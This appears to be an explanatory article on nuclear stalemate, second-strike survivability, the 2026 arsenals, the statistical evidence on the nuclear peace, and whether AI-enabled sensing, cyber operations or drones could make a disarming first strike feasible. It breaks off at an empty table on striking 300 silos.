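# Nuclear deterrence and the prospect that AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete

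## Nuclear stalemate and the terms used to describe it

A nuclear stalemate exists when neither of two nuclear-armed states can destroy the other's nuclear forces well enough to escape ruinous retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a stalemate in the 1960s, and the United States and Russia are still in one. Most analysts think the United States and China are too, but they are less confident because China's nuclear force is much smaller. Many scholars think nuclear stalemate is a large part of why the great powers have not fought a major war with one another since 1945.

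Advances in artificial intelligence have led some strategists to ask how long the nuclear stalemate will last. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the stakes in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. They argue that while deterrence holds, even a state far ahead in AI has to limit its demands on a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermined deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce its rivals with much less to hold it back.

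### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by making the expected harm to it exceed its expected gain. In the simplest model, a state considering an attack compares its gain, G, with the damage it would suffer from retaliation, D, multiplied by the probability of retaliation, p. It holds back if p × D is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make D enormous, so deterrence can work even when p is small. If D is a hundred times G, for example, a two per cent chance of retaliation is enough.

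That probability depends partly on whether a leader would dare to retaliate and partly on whether the state would have any weapons left to do it with. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When both sides have that capability, the situation is called mutual assured destruction. A state has nuclear primacy if it could disarm a nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. These definitions depend heavily on how much damage counts as unacceptable, and there is no agreed number for that.

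A first strike has to be a "counterforce" attack, meaning an attack on the opponent's military forces, in this case its nuclear weapons and their command system. Bombing cities would leave the opponent's missiles intact and give it a strong reason to fire them. Retaliation can target cities and industry, which strategists call a "countervalue" attack. It needs neither surprise nor great accuracy, because cities are large, easily damaged and do not move. The side that strikes first must therefore find and destroy nearly all of its targets at about the same time, while the defender needs only a few weapons to get through.

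This is why the number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the total. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts Britain's total at about 225 warheads. At any time, about 40 of them are at sea on a single submarine. An enemy that destroyed every British base would still face those 40. Russia has about 1,796 deployed warheads. Even an unprecedented attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about 18.

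### How nuclear forces survive

Survivability is the chance that a weapon or force is still usable after an enemy attack. States increase it by hardening their weapons, hiding them, moving them or launching them before they are hit, and the mix of methods varies with the kind of base.

A silo is an underground tube of concrete and steel that holds one missile. Commercial satellites can photograph silos, so they depend on hardening for protection. A warhead has to land very close to destroy a silo, and an attacker must use at least one warhead on each. The United States keeps all 400 of its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Each missile now carries a single warhead, which makes it an unattractive target because an attacker has to use one or two warheads to destroy it.

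A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. It is much less resistant to blast than a silo, but crews can park it under netting or bridges, or in tunnels, and move it before an enemy can strike its last known position. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 mobile ICBM launchers and 126 silos, with the mobile missiles accounting for about half of the warheads that Russia's land-based missiles can carry. According to Kristensen and Korda, China has 132 mobile launchers for its longest-range missiles. The United States has none. Winter-Levy attributes this to politics, arguing that Americans would not have accepted nuclear missiles being driven on their roads.

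A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles. It can stay submerged for months in a very large and opaque ocean, and specialists generally regard it as the most survivable kind of nuclear force. The United States has 14, each with room for 20 missiles. At the usual load of four or five warheads per missile, one submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads. A submarine in port is an easy target, so the number at sea matters more than the size of the fleet.

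Bombers are the most exposed to a surprise attack. They sit at a few airfields, and Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that arming them would take hours or days. Given warning, bombers can disperse or take off, and a government can call them back, which it cannot do with a missile.

The remaining method is launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation once sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. It allows a state to use weapons that would not survive a hit, but leaders must decide within minutes on evidence that might be false. To guard against false alarms, Russia and the United States require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radar, to confirm an attack. China appears to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon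 assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

All of these forces depend on nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, command posts, people and communications through which leaders decide to use nuclear weapons and send the order. A submarine may be safe from attack but useless for retaliation if nobody can send it orders.

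States choose differently among these options. Britain relies on submarines alone, and France adds aircraft with cruise missiles. The United States has a "triad" of silos, submarines and bombers, while Russia and China have all of those and mobile launchers too. Variety protects an arsenal because a method that finds mobile launchers in a forest does not help find submarines, and an attacker has to succeed against both at the same time.

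### How the stalemate arose

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. In the four years between, the only deterrents to an American nuclear attack were the small number of American bombs and the strength of the Soviet army.

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but did not produce a stalemate. Through the 1950s the United States had a much larger stockpile, a large bomber force and airfields close to Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had few aircraft that could reach North America, and American bombers could hope to destroy them on the ground. It flew the first ICBM in 1957, but by 1961 it had deployed only a handful, and these took hours to prepare for launch. An American first strike in those years might have succeeded, but American leaders could not be sure of that, and Soviet weapons could in any case have devastated Western Europe.

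Both sides then built forces that could survive a first strike. The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in late 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles went into silos in 1962. The Soviet Union followed, deploying modern missile submarines from the late 1960s and building more than a thousand silos by about 1970. Vulnerability became mutual gradually, with no exact date, but by the end of the 1960s neither government could expect to disarm the other.

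The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for well over a decade before it had a dependable second-strike capability. Having nuclear weapons does not by itself make a state safe from a first strike, and a state that is safe could in principle lose that safety while keeping its weapons.

### The nine arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The usable stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

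| State | First test | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | no confirmed test | 0 | 90 | 90 |
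| All nine | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) gives the same totals, but it is not an independent check because the two lists share their main compilers. The figures also vary a lot in quality. The American figure starts from an official count of 3,748 warheads in September 2023. For Russia, US Strategic Command gave a total of about 4,600 in March 2026, somewhat higher than the lists' figure, and Israel discloses nothing about its arsenal.

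China's nuclear strength is harder to assess. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new silos. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, so the total of 620 is a poor guide to how many it could fire at short notice. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

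The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, mostly during the 1990s. It is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, though part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of the Russian force.

### US-Russian limits after New START

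The first agreement between Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals was SALT I in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments signed the last, New START, in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* gives its central limits for each side as 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

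New START had been failing for years before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The treaty's terms allowed no further extension, and the United States and Russia had negotiated no successor since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *Extension of New START Central Limits*, 2026).

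Russia had offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington rejected the offer, and a State Department official called the treaty a "bad deal". The Trump administration wants an agreement that includes China, which refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Russia has still indicated that it will stay within the old limits for now.

In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to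 expect formal negotiations soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent if it abandoned the limits. Loading the extra warheads would take hours or days for bombers and months for submarines, while changing the warheads on every ICBM could take several years. The extra warheads would let an attacker aim more weapons at each target it can already locate, but they would not end the stalemate by themselves, because they do not help anyone find a submarine. Without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, each side has to rely more on its own intelligence to assess the other's forces.

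### Three roles for AI

Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid" first strike, which requires knowing where every weapon is. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, so no order to retaliate gets through. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires. AI might help with each of these, in quite different roles.

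One role for AI is analysing sensor data. Winter-Levy gives the example of software that combines sonar recordings, readings of the magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar images that might show a submarine's faint wake. An analyst with only one of these sources might see only noise. Software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up, so somebody still has to put enough sensors in the right places.

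AI can also carry out operations itself. In a cyberattack, for example, an AI system might break into the networks a state uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. AI could also guide large numbers of underwater drones. These operations require more than a good guess about where a weapon is, because they have to succeed against a defender who is trying to stop them, and probably without a full rehearsal.

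The third role, speeding up weapons research and manufacture, is the hardest to assess. AI might help a state design better sensors and interceptors and build far more of them, or it might find methods that nobody has thought of. Winter-Levy concedes that the last possibility is very hard to reason about in advance. Much depends on the pace of these advances, because a rival can usually find some countermeasure within years but may not within weeks.

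States have also begun using AI inside their own nuclear command systems, which is a separate issue. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of these systems. The field is very secretive, but the general assumption is that AI mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and handling routine monitoring, and has no part in launch authority or targeting.

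Whether AI could end the nuclear stalemate in any of these roles is a separate question from whether states would then disarm. Strategic obsolescence is the loss of the military or political value that made a weapon worth keeping, even if the weapon still works. An arsenal can lose that value against one opponent and keep it against others. Russian missiles that no longer deterred the United States might still deter China or frighten a neighbour without nuclear weapons. Russia might also respond to the loss by building more missiles.

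## How nuclear weapons restrain great powers, and how strong the evidence is

The main explanation for restraint between nuclear powers is the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to this theory, when two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war against the other in any useful sense. Greater strength alone can therefore no longer settle a dispute between them, and the outcome depends more on how much each side cares about the issue and how much risk it will take.

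Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, made the first part of this argument in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but now had to be to prevent them, which required a guaranteed ability to retaliate. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, complained that people had come to treat that ability as automatic. After a surprise attack, he explained, a retaliatory force has to survive, receive an order, reach enemy territory and get through the defences. If it fails at any step, it cannot retaliate, however large it was before the attack.

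The economist Thomas Schelling explained how two states that had met Wohlstetter's conditions would bargain. In earlier wars an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people. Nuclear missiles can do that harm without a victory first, so the losing side can still destroy the winner. A threat to start a nuclear war over the status of a distant city is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can make war more likely without deciding to start one, for example by putting its forces on alert or sending ships to enforce a blockade. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Each government then has to decide how much more danger it will accept, and the one with less at stake will tend to give way first.

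Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that even a small nuclear force is enough to deter if it can survive an attack, and that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. Robert Jervis stated the theory most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He thought the state defending the status quo would usually have the advantage, because states tend to care more about keeping what they have than gaining something new.

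Avey (2023), reviewing four books on the subject, writes that if the theory is right, arms races should also be pointless, allies and strategic territory should matter less, and crises should be rare. Major war between nuclear powers has been rare, as the theory predicts, but the other predictions fit the record poorly.

Avey also points out that the theory relies on leaders not having full control over escalation. If they did, they could fight a conventional war without risking a nuclear one, since neither side would choose to destroy itself. Leaders hold back partly because they fear accidents, false alarms and subordinates who act without orders. These dangers grow in a crisis, when both sides ready their forces and set off procedures they have never tested together. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed into Soviet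 airspace.

### The attacker's calculation

A state that thinks it could disarm a rival faces a gamble. Let p now be the chance that its first strike succeeds, so that the chance of retaliation is 1 − p. Let G be the attacker's gain if the strike succeeds and D the damage it suffers if the strike fails. Let I be the cost of attacking whatever the result, such as fallout, sanctions and the hostility of other states. The expected value of striking is pG − (1 − p)D − I, and this is above zero only if

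G > ((1 − p)D + I) / p

The table shows how large the gain must be when D is 1000.

| Chance of disarming the rival (p) | Threshold if I = 0 | Threshold if I = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1000 | 1100 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 167 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 61 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 51 |

If I is zero, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth about a ninth of the damage it is risking. At 99 per cent, a prize worth a hundredth is enough. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the threshold from 9000 to 1000, but that still equals the damage, and very few disputes are worth that much. Better ways of finding and destroying weapons therefore matter most when an attacker is already close to complete success. At that point I starts to make up most of the threshold, which can never fall below it.

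The formula assigns no expected damage to doing nothing, which may be wrong in a crisis. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is about to strike first and cause the full damage of 1000. The expected damage from waiting is then 50, and at p = 0.9 the threshold for attacking falls from 111 to about 56. The rival can reason the same way, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

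Leaders also do not know p. Their advisers can estimate it from the number of targets and the chance of finding and hitting each one, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Suppose the advisers estimate 0.99, and the leader thinks there is a one in ten chance that their method is badly wrong and the true figure is 0.5. The combined chance of success is then about 0.94, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 63. Such doubt protects a weak nuclear force and may be a major reason no state has ever attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival.

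The formula also allows only two outcomes, while a real strike might leave the rival with one warhead or fifty. It omits the leader's revulsion at killing millions of people, unless the leader counts that as part of I.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if mutual deterrence makes both sides confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. This idea became known as the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level could produce instability below it. Jervis replied that no challenger could be sure of keeping the fighting limited.

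The usual test cases are the two most serious direct clashes between nuclear-armed neighbours in the twentieth century. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. That summer Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) list two Soviet threats against China that year. China rejected the demand to leave the island but, after further minor fighting, accepted the demand to negotiate over the border.

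The 1969 clashes show that two nuclear-armed states can fight, but they do not fit Snyder's explanation well because the nuclear balance was lopsided rather than stable. China had first tested a nuclear weapon less than five years earlier and had few means of delivering one. The longer record is ambiguous. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, find that conflict between China and the Soviet Union was low while only the Soviet Union had the bomb and rose substantially after China acquired it. Conflict subsided again after about two decades. The bomb may not explain the rise, however, since the two countries were allies for much of the earlier period and had fallen out by the time of the Chinese test.

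The Kargil war is a better fit. In the winter and spring of 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India drove most of them out in a war that killed more than 1,000 people, but it kept its forces from crossing the line. According to Avey, this is the only war between two nuclear-armed states in Correlates of War, the standard academic dataset of wars.

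Kargil has at least two contradictory explanations. In Snyder's, Pakistan attacked because nuclear war seemed unlikely. The game theorist Robert Powell argues that the danger of nuclear war was high enough to stop India from using its full conventional strength, which gave Pakistan room for a smaller attack. Evidence about motives does not settle the disagreement. Bailo and Goldsmith cite one scholar who, relying on India's army chief, attributes Indian restraint to concern for world opinion, and another who dismisses this and credits Pakistan's arsenal.

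To avoid relying on arguments about motives, Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much conflict three pairs of rivals would have had if the second state had never acquired nuclear weapons. For each pair, they took between 17 and 27 other pairs with a similar history of conflict and weighted them so that their combined record matched the real pair's as closely as possible before the second state acquired the weapons. They then compared the two records after that point. India and Pakistan fought more than the estimate, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The method suits the problem, but the study covers only three cases, and the North Korean one had only a few years of data after 2006.

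Other work gives the paradox more support. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, builds a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because a conventional war is more frightening if it could turn nuclear at any moment. If this is right, AI that weakened second-strike forces might make conventional wars rarer but nuclear war more likely.

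Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only direct fighting. Adding indirect conflicts to the data, they find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. The many Cold War examples include Soviet support for North Vietnam and American support for the Afghan resistance. It is hard to say how much of this the weapons caused, because nuclear-armed states also tend to have distant interests and the money to pursue them.

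### What the statistical studies can establish

Most statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war use data on pairs of states, year by year. Researchers record whether the two states fought, how many of them had nuclear weapons, and other factors that affect the risk of war, such as distance and military strength. They then estimate how the chance of conflict changes with nuclear status.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) examined all pairs of states. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them fell sharply, although they took more risks in minor disputes. When only one had them, both disputes and war became more likely. These results are close to what the theory of the nuclear revolution and Snyder's paradox together predict.

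The result about war did not hold up. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that the earlier work estimated pairs of nuclear-armed states to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. No plausible theory predicts an effect of that size, and Bell and Miller (2013), in their account of the replication, attribute it to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. Nuclear pairs were also not more likely to clash at low levels, once the analysis accounted for how often they had fought before getting the bomb.

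"Not significantly less likely" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the data contain so few relevant cases. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of these, including allies like Britain and France, had no conflict at all. The five pairs with the most conflict fought one war, Kargil, in a combined 193 years of observation. If such pairs would have fought a war every 50 years on average without nuclear weapons, the expected number of wars would be almost four, but chance alone would still produce one or none about 10 per cent of the time. So nuclear weapons could have prevented three-quarters of the wars between these states and the result would still miss the usual 5 per cent standard for significance.

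Estimates of how nuclear weapons affect behavior also depend on which countries are compared. Pooling every pair of countries in the world means using Tanzania and Turkey to estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis that allows for such differences between pairs, finds that Bell and Miller's evidence of nuclear states becoming more aggressive is not robust. It does find a robust deterrent effect, in that other states are less likely to target a state that has nuclear weapons.

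Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States often build nuclear weapons because they are already in danger, so a simple comparison can make the weapons look as if they cause conflict. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a state builds the bomb but have no separate influence on whether it fights. They use only the variation in nuclear status that those factors explain, and find that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. The weakness is the assumption that the factors have no separate influence on fighting. A state's technical and industrial capacity, for example, affects its ability to wage war as well as its ability to build a bomb.

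Studies of this kind usually record whether a state has nuclear weapons, while the theory is about whether those weapons would survive an attack. They therefore put the Soviet Union of 1950 in the same category as the Soviet Union of 1975. This makes the studies a poor test of what would happen if a state kept its weapons but lost its second-strike capability.

Sechser and Fuhrmann study coercion instead of war, which gives them more cases. They use 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They count a threat as successful if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. Adjusting for the balance of conventional power, the stakes and other factors changes the figures to 29 and 41 per cent, and the difference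 between them is not statistically significant. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

They argue that a nuclear attack is a poor way to get most of what states demand. It cannot free hostages or capture a city intact, and the challenger rarely has enough at stake to justify one. The United States could not get North Korea to return the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or get Iran to release the embassy hostages in 1979.

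One objection is that selection may bias the result, because targets likely to give way to a nuclear power may do so before anyone makes a threat, leaving only the stubborn ones in the dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this and found that nuclear-armed challengers were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership, which suggests that they were not picking unusually hard fights. A model that jointly estimated whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work gave similar results. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, still object that states which enter a crisis knowing about the other side's arsenal have already taken it into account, so its effect will not show up in who wins. They argue that it should show up when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise.

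By contrast, a 2013 study by Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads tended to win (discussed by the think tank CNAS, 2014). Sechser and Fuhrmann object to his list of crises, which records a 1964 hostage rescue in Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had not threatened the Soviets.

If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a state that neutralised a rival's nuclear arsenal could not simply use its own to dictate terms. But a great power that lost its deterrent would also lose its main protection against the other side's conventional forces, and the dataset has no close precedent for that situation.

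### Other causes of peace, and luck

John Mueller, an American political scientist, argued in the late 1980s that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to preventing a third world war. In his view, the Second World War had shown the victors what another conventional war would cost, and they were mostly content with the world that followed. The Soviet Union preferred supporting revolutions to invading Western Europe. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but a person who is reasonably happy with life will do neither. If he is right, conventional weapons alone might deter great powers from fighting.

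Bell and Miller add that most nuclear-armed states are far apart, which gives them fewer reasons to fight. There were also long periods of peace before nuclear weapons existed. Europe's great powers, for example, did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914.

Jervis replied that leaders can hope to avoid the worst damage of a conventional war by winning quickly. German leaders in 1939 knew how destructive the First World War had been, but they thought they could win the next one quickly, and in 1940 they nearly did. Nobody can expect to escape the damage from a few hundred nuclear warheads by fighting well. This is a good answer to the claim that nuclear weapons made no difference, because it identifies something that conventional weapons cannot do, but it does not show that there would have been a war without nuclear weapons. The causes Mueller and Jervis propose could both have helped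 keep the peace, and their effects are hard to separate because there was only one Cold War.

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, makes a different criticism, that scholars and officials have credited deterrence and good management for outcomes that depended on luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to use it and another officer talked him out of it. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have managed that danger, because neither knew what was happening. An E-International Relations review of Lieber and Press's book, discussed below, also credits "tremendous luck" for the absence of another nuclear catastrophe.

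A simple calculation supports Pelopidas. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. At 2 per cent a year, that chance would have been 20 per cent. Eighty years without a nuclear war suggest that the annual risk was not much more than 3 or 4 per cent, but they do not show whether the system is very safe or would probably fail within a century.

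Defenders of deterrence can accept most of this. Pelopidas's cases concern accidental war, and deterrence is mainly supposed to prevent deliberate war. In Avey's account, fear of an accident helps make leaders careful, so deterrence depends partly on some real danger. A system with no risk of accidents might make conventional wars more likely, while one with a high risk would eventually end in disaster, and nobody knows where the Cold War fell between the two.

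### Why nuclear powers keep competing

The superpowers never relaxed, though they should have been able to if a second-strike capability makes a state safe from its worst enemies. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack. Both also kept buying nuclear weapons long after they had enough to destroy each other.

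Lieber and Press (2020), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, argue that this was mostly sensible. A nuclear stalemate is hard to create, as the Soviet experience showed. It is also reversible, so a state must keep watching for new weapons that could end it, and may seek such weapons itself. A stalemate also does not deter everything. A state that relies on nuclear threats to stop a stronger conventional army needs forces it could plausibly use in a limited way, which gives its opponent a reason to build weapons that can destroy those forces.

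Defenders of the theory have usually blamed the competition on bad judgement, arguing that military services wanted bigger budgets and leaders failed to grasp that superiority had stopped mattering. The books that Avey reviews reject this. One of them, by Brendan Rittenhouse Green, uses declassified records from three American administrations to argue that officials had strategic reasons for competing. Avey replies that the United States is unusual because it has promised to defend many distant allies and has worked harder than any other state to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have behaved much more as the theory predicts, keeping modest forces and not trying to disarm anyone.

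Lieber and Press do not dispute that nuclear weapons help keep the peace. They call these weapons the most effective instruments of deterrence ever invented and oppose deep cuts, because small arsenals are easier to destroy as sensors and accuracy improve. But they deny that the nuclear stalemate lasts without effort. American and Soviet behaviour supports them, since both governments spent heavily for decades on the assumption that the other might escape the stalemate. That spending is weaker evidence that escape was possible, because governments also spend heavily on dangers that never arrive.

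### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The war in Ukraine has shown what a very large nuclear arsenal can fail to deter. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into the country and launched from cargo trucks parked nearby. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Some of the drones found their own targets with AI software trained to recognise Russian aircraft, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

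Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Russia had about 52 Tu-95MS bombers at the time and no longer makes them. Even so, the attack barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate. CSIS estimates that bombers account for only 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads, and on a rough calculation the lost aircraft could have carried 2 or 3 per cent of the total.

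Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. CSIS thinks the Ukrainian attack met that condition, yet there was no public sign that Russia changed its nuclear posture. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that this is because Russian doctrine is aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war, and such attacks in a local conventional war will not bring a nuclear response.

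Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues from the war in Ukraine that missiles, submarines and bombers can do little to deter cheap drones while their owners remain unwilling to use nuclear weapons. That is true of Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival and had little reason to hold back, but less true of NATO. Its members have armed Ukraine but have not sent forces to fight Russia, although their combined conventional strength is far greater than Russia's. Russia also responds more sharply when it thinks the West is involved. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at targets inside Russia in November 2024, Russia struck Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

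Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons also matters. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) argues that the costs and benefits of using nuclear weapons leave openings for weaker, non-nuclear states to exploit. Russia could not reduce any nuclear threat by striking Ukraine, and it had no reason to think that the loss of a few bombers began an attempt to disarm it. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to ask within minutes whether an attack on their silos and submarines was next.

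## Calculating whether a first strike could disarm an opponent

Analysts estimate the result of a first strike by calculating the chance of destroying one target, then extending it to the whole force. Silos are the easiest case because they do not move and the attacker knows where they are. The result depends on how accurate, powerful and reliable the attacker's warheads are, how many it has, and whether the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

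### One silo

The calculation begins with two distances. The lethal radius, LR, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The circular error probable, CEP, is the usual measure of accuracy, and half the warheads land within that distance of the aim point. If the errors are random and have the same spread in every direction, the chance K that one warhead destroys the silo is

K = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2)

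If CEP equals LR, K is 0.5. Halving the CEP raises the exponent to 4 and K to about 0.94. Increasing the yield helps less because LR grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling LR takes a warhead eight times as powerful.

The defender can shrink LR by hardening the silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives the example of an American missile of moderate accuracy and yield that might well destroy a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one hardened to 2,000. As a rough rule, LR varies inversely with the cube root of the pressure a silo can withstand. Hardening from 300 to 2,000 would therefore cut LR by nearly half and lower a K of 0.94 to about 0.54.

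Missiles also fail. If R is the chance that a missile and its warhead work, and K is the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo, one warhead's chance of success is R × K. With n warheads from separate missiles, the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − (1 − RK)^n. If R is 0.88 and K is 0.94, one warhead succeeds about 83 per cent of the time, and two raise the chance to 97 per cent. If both came from the same missile, one engine failure would stop both from reaching the silo, and the chance would be only about 88 per cent.

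In the online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale writes that AI could probably speed up work on guidance, since much of it is signal processing and warhead software. But in this example, even perfect guidance would raise a single warhead's chance of destroying its target only from 83 to 88 per cent. To do better than that, the attacker would need more reliable missiles, or more of them.

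American planners use the same inputs. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction under which the armed services test their weapons to estimate their reliability and CEP. Planners use these estimates to calculate "damage expectancy". The instruction also covers the reliability of command-and-control procedures.

### Three hundred silos

Even with a high chance of destroying each silo, an attacker can have almost no chance of destroying them all. The table shows this for a force of 300 silos, roughly the scale of the three fields that satellite images revealed in China in 2021. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) states that each field can hold scores of missiles. The table uses the same reliability and accuracy as before and assumes that every warhead succeeds or fails independently.

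| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Chance of destroying each silo | Average number of silos surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
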